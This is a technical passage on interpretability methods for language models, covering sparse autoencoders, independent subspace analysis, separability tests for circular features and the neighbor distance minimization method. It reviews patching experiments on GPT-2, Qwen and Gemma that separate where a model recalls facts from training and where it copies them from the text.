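Even a perfect measure of distinctness would not determine how distinct the components should be. Algebra is part of mathematics, so accurate components for the two must overlap. Suppose 10% of texts are about mathematics and 2% are about algebra. If each component scores 1 on texts about its subject and 0 on all others, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.43.

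A penalty on correlated scores could remove this correlation by making the mathematics component inactive on about 92% of the algebra texts. The component would then represent "mathematics, but usually not algebra", which would make it misleading. This problem is called feature absorption.

A penalty on directions is less restrictive. The SAE can use one direction for mathematics and a perpendicular one for whatever distinguishes algebra from the rest of mathematics. Both can activate on algebra texts, so their scores may remain correlated. But if the network's direction for algebra includes part of its mathematics direction, perpendicular components split up a direction that later layers may use as a whole. As with height and weight, whether to split it depends on what the network does with the information.

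*Priors in Time* (2025) raises a related objection about independence over time. An SAE encodes each token separately, and its sparsity penalty for a text is the sum of its tokens' penalties. In the probabilistic interpretation that Daubechies and colleagues used for brain maps, adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so an ordinary SAE assumes that its scores are independent across tokens as well as across components.

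Language violates this assumption because topics, speakers and grammatical structures usually last for many words. The penalty is the same whether a finance component scores 1 on ten consecutive words or on a single word in each of ten unrelated texts, although the first pattern is far more plausible.

The assumption does not force a component's scores on neighbouring tokens to be independent. If the activations clearly contain information about finance at every token, the component will stay active because turning it off would increase the reconstruction error. The assumption matters more when the evidence at one token is weak, since the SAE can't use its scores on neighbouring tokens to decide whether the component should be active. Penalising correlations between components would not help, because the penalty compares scores on the same token. A component can be uncorrelated with all the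 others at each token while its score still depends strongly on its own score at the previous token. The lagged covariances discussed earlier use this dependence to separate sources.

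## Can independence identify subspaces instead of single directions?

Suppose a network has one component for each day of the week. If the seven days are equally common among the words that name a day, any two of these components have a correlation of −1/6 on those words, because one day rules out the others. PCA and ICA require uncorrelated scores, so they can't return all seven unchanged. But the day may well be independent of other variables, such as the word's position in the text. It may make more sense to require independence only between variables, and to allow any dependence among components for the same variable. Each variable then gets its own subspace, which can be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

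### Independent subspace analysis

Cardoso extended ICA from single directions to subspaces, an approach now called independent subspace analysis. The data are still a linear mixture, x = As, but the sources come in groups, s = (s₁, …, sₘ), where each sᵢ is a vector. Different groups are independent, while sources in the same group may depend on each other in any way. In *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024) study a broader version, partitioned ICA, which can also impose conditions within the groups.

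Independence between groups does not determine the axes inside a group, because rotating the scores within a group does not change its independence from the others. At best, the method can identify a subspace for days of the week, for example, but not a direction for Monday. It also needs some restriction on group size, because a single group containing all the sources always satisfies the independence requirement.

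Comon's theorem does not extend directly to groups of sources. If four sources a, b, c and d are independent, the groups (a, b) and (c, d) are independent of each other, but so are (a, c) and (b, d), so we can't use independence to determine which grouping is right.

Garrote-López and Stephenson exclude such cases with a condition that goes back to work by Fabian Theis in 2004. They divide the matrix that relates the two solutions into blocks, one for each pair of an old and a new group, and require every block to be zero or full rank. The block from (a, b) to (a, c) keeps a and loses b, so it is neither zero nor full rank. The condition makes the subspaces unique up to order if the groups are of equal size and none is Gaussian, whereas ICA allows one Gaussian source.

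Garrote-López and Stephenson also prove a version for groups of different sizes. It requires only a typical cumulant tensor of order three or higher in which every entry that involves two groups is zero, rather than full independence between groups. If the sources within each group are also mean independent, a further condition on the cumulants makes the individual directions identifiable again. But the condition on the blocks concerns an unknown matrix, so an analyst can't check it in advance.

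### Features that need several dimensions

The regrouping of a, b, c and d is possible because each group splits into independent parts. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test for this. They rotate a feature's scores, cut them into two parts a and b, and measure the mutual information between the parts. The separability index is the lowest value that any rotation gives:

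S(f) = min I(a; b)

It is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. Latitude and longitude are their example of a feature that separates.

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week, all equally likely, at equal distances around a circle. The two coordinates are uncorrelated however we rotate the axes, so covariance gives no reason to keep them together. But specifying a day takes 2.81 bits, and the mutual information between the coordinates is at least 1.95 bits for every rotation, so the circle is far from separable.

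Engels and colleagues also treat a feature as reducible if it is a mixture of parts that never occur together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. They measure this with a mixture index, which is the largest share of the feature's points that fits within a narrow band. A true multi-dimensional feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To search for such features in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues sorted SAE directions into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and applied both tests to the results. The circles they had already spotted by eye, for days, months and years of the twentieth century, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Combining the two measures differently moved the months from 28th to 105th. They could not say why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind.

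Larger models use such circles. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", then moved the activation's point on the circle to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so finding a subspace is not evidence that a model can use it for a given task.

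### Minimising the distance between neighbours

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) try to divide a layer's whole activation space into independent subspaces. They argue that mutually exclusive features can share dimensions, while features that often occur together need separate ones.

They illustrate this with a toy network like the one Elhage and colleagues used. The network must store 40 features in 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features form two groups of 20. On each input, a group has no active feature 25% of the time, and otherwise has exactly one, chosen at random, with a strength between 0 and 1. After training, features from different groups were orthogonal, while features in the same group overlapped. Each group occupied five dimensions. When each group had no active feature 75% of the time,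 the separation was weaker, because features from different groups were rarely active together.

Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), has to find the two subspaces from the 12-dimensional activations alone:

1. Multiply every activation by an orthogonal matrix R and cut the result into small pieces of equal size, here six pieces of two coordinates. Each piece is a subspace.
2. Within each subspace, find every activation's nearest neighbour among a sample of other activations.
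3. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, keep it orthogonal, and repeat with new activations.
4. After many such steps, estimate the mutual information between each pair of subspaces and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge pairs that exceed a threshold, and look for neighbours in the merged subspace from then on.
5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

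To see why short distances help, suppose one group has three features in the horizontal plane and another has two along the vertical axis, with at most one feature per group active at a time. If we project the points onto the horizontal plane, they all lie on three lines, so most have a close neighbour. Projecting onto a vertical plane mixes the two groups, so the points spread out over the plane and their neighbours are further away.

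The method is also related to total correlation. As in ICA, a rotation leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so lowering the entropies of the separate subspaces lowers their total correlation. One can estimate entropy from the average logarithm of the distance to the nearest neighbour, and shorter distances mean lower entropy. The connection is only approximate because the standard entropy estimate multiplies the logarithms by the subspace's dimension, while NDM minimises the distances themselves. NDM doesn't use logarithms because they did not help in preliminary experiments.

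NDM does not whiten the data, so its subspaces are always orthogonal in the original activation space. It could not separate the two sources along (1, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, although ICA can.

NDM worked almost perfectly on the toy network. Each of the six small subspaces came to depend on only one group, and merging them produced two six-dimensional subspaces, one per group. With 160 features in 32 dimensions, or 400 in 64, the result was only nearly correct because the search for R sometimes stopped at a poor solution.

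### Patching subspaces in GPT-2

Nobody knows the true subspaces of a language model, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which other researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small finds the answer. In one, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To do this, it keeps track of where the repeated name first occurred and avoids that name. If the sentence began with "John and Mary" instead, that position would change but the answer would not.

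Huang and Hahn ran the model on both sentences. At a chosen layer and word, they replaced the original activation's coordinates in one subspace with those from the altered sentence, rotated the result back and continued the forward pass. If that subspace holds the position, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" should shrink. They repeated this for every subspace and averaged the effects over 1,000 sentences.

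If a variable has its own subspace, one subspace should produce nearly all of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For S subspaces with effects Δ₁, …, Δ_S, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

G is 0 if all the effects are equal, 0.5 if half of the subspaces share the whole effect equally, and 1 − 1/S if one subspace has the whole effect. One huge subspace that contained everything would also give a high G. Huang and Hahn therefore calculated G twice more, once after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions and once after dividing it by the subspace's variance.

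The other task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Changing 32 to 01 removes this restriction. NDM divided the layer into 13 subspaces. Patching one of them, with 64 dimensions, lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points, while patching the next most important one lowered it by 5. The Gini coefficient of these effects was 0.72.

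The table compares the subspaces found by NDM with those Huang and Hahn obtained by clustering SAE features, a method they adapted from Engels and colleagues. Each cell gives three coefficients in order, for the raw effects, the effects per dimension, and the effects per unit of variance.

| Information changed | NDM | Clustered SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Previous word, layer 4 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 |
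| Position of repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 |
| Position of repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 |
| Repeated name itself, layer 8 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The better of two PCA variants averaged 0.38, and a random rotation averaged 0.21. Huang and Hahn consider scores above 0.6 satisfactory. By that standard, NDM did very well on the previous word but fell short on two of the three measures for the repeated name.

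NDM and the SAE clusters have nearly equal unadjusted effects, averaging 0.69 and 0.68. NDM's lead comes from the adjusted measures, especially the per-dimension measure (0.71 against 0.42). The SAE clusters apparently also concentrate much of the information in one subspace, but that subspace tends to be large.

The average of 0.71 is also a best case, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and reported the one that did best on these same five tests. The 24 averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, with a mean of 0.63. All but two were above 0.56, the best average among 13 SAE configurations, so NDM's lead does not depend on one particular combination of settings. The choice of text also affects the result. The best settings averaged only 0.61 with activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data.

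Patching can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that replacing part of an activation can trigger a pathway the model does not normally use, making an irrelevant subspace seem important. Huang and Hahn reply that the splits that cause this illusion leave the subspaces strongly dependent on each other, and that NDM avoids such splits. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because NDM reduces dependence without eliminating it.

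The larger gap is that the baselines did not include ICA or any existing algorithm for independent subspace analysis. The tests show that NDM's subspaces match known variables better than the baselines' subspaces, but they don't show that neighbour distances are the best way to look for independence.

### What the subspaces contain

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn projected an activation onto it, searched about 1.2 million other activations for similar projections, and looked for what the matching texts had in common. For the word "a" in layer 4, for example, the matches shared the current word in one subspace, the previous word in another, the position in a third and the general topic in a fourth. Each of these subspaces played the same role for other words.

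But the subspaces are less distinct than this example suggests. Five of the 11 subspaces in layer 4 mostly record the last few words, with slight differences, and together they take up 512 of the 768 dimensions. Another subspace usually records whether the current word is a repetition, but records the word itself when the word isn't repeated. Huang and Hahn suspect that this subspace may combine two that NDM failed to separate.

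Huang and Hahn found no clear meaning for two subspaces in layer 4 and four of the 13 in layer 9. Such subspaces can still matter. In one layer 8 subspace, nearly all the activations point the same way. It looked just like an unexplained subspace in layer 4, but it had by far the largest effect when they changed the position of the repeated name. They did not interpret subspaces from a random rotation for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the readability is due to NDM.

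### Facts from memory and facts from the text

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. No one had mapped these models in the same detail, so they created a conflict between the text and what the model learned in training. For example, the text states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model later has to name the field of his prize. It can copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics" from its training.

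They altered the text in two ways. First, they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model could still copy the name but had nothing to recall. In the other version, they replaced only the first mention, which removed the match that copying depends on but left recall possible. A subspace used for only one of these processes should have an effect in only one of the two cases.

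Qwen normally gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. When Huang and Hahn patched one 256-dimensional subspace with activations from the text without a known name, this rose to 100%. Patching the same subspace with activations from the other altered text did not change how often Qwen gave the recalled answer. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Some of Gemma's subspaces were similarly selective. But with random rotations, PCA or the original axes, a subspace that had a strong effect in one case usually had a strong effect in the other.

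This is good evidence that NDM can separate two processes in models larger than GPT-2. But as Huang and Hahn acknowledge, it doesn't show what the subspaces contain, because a subspace could affect recall by carrying the person's name instead of the fact. They again chose the best of several settings, and the experiment covers only one kind of fact.

### Must separate variables be orthogonal?

NDM assumes that a network stores different variables in orthogonal subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences generated by five hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data marked them as separate.

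To predict the next token, a network needs to track the likely state of each of five processes. Storing these separately takes two dimensions per process, or 10 in total, whereas representing every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The trained networks used about 10 dimensions, with the processes in orthogonal subspaces. Larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. When the processes could not be separated without losing information, the networks still began with separate subspaces and added dimensions later in training.

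However, Shai and colleagues require only that the processes be independent given the observed tokens. In one of their experiments, each process influenced the next, so the processes' states were correlated. Orthogonal subspaces can therefore hold statistically dependent variables, and NDM might merge those subspaces. Huang and Hahn expect this to happen with a city's country and continent, which share a lot of information.

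The size of the subspaces is another limitation. In GPT-2, NDM started with 32-dimensional subspaces and could only merge them, so it could never return more than 24 subspaces. It could not isolate a circle for the days of the week, which needs only two dimensions. Huang and Hahn think models probably store simple variables such as sentiment in very small subspaces, and suggest starting NDM from smaller subspaces. Even with the current sizes, dividing one layer of Qwen or Gemma took about eight hours on a powerful graphics processor.

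### Subspaces chosen by sparsity

More recent methods find subspaces without requiring independence. The block-sparse featurizer, introduced by Fel and colleagues in 2026, is an SAE whose directions are grouped into small blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a version that keeps only the k blocks with the largest scores overall but places no sparsity limit on the scores inside a block. A whole circle can therefore become a single component. The blocks may also overlap, so they don't have to divide up a fixed number of dimensions as NDM's subspaces do.

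*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar method that adjusts the effective size of each block during training. The paper proves that, for a single feature and a wide enough block, the best solution recovers the feature's subspace instead of splitting it among several blocks. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides the activations into local regions, each with its own few directions of variation.

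Sparsity and independence could identify different subspaces. A block-sparse method favours variables that are absent from most inputs, such as the day of the week. Every token has a position, and every token but the first has a previous token. NDM found subspaces for both of these variables. Running the two kinds of method on the same layers and patching their subspaces in the same way would show whether independence-based methods find variables that block-sparse methods miss.
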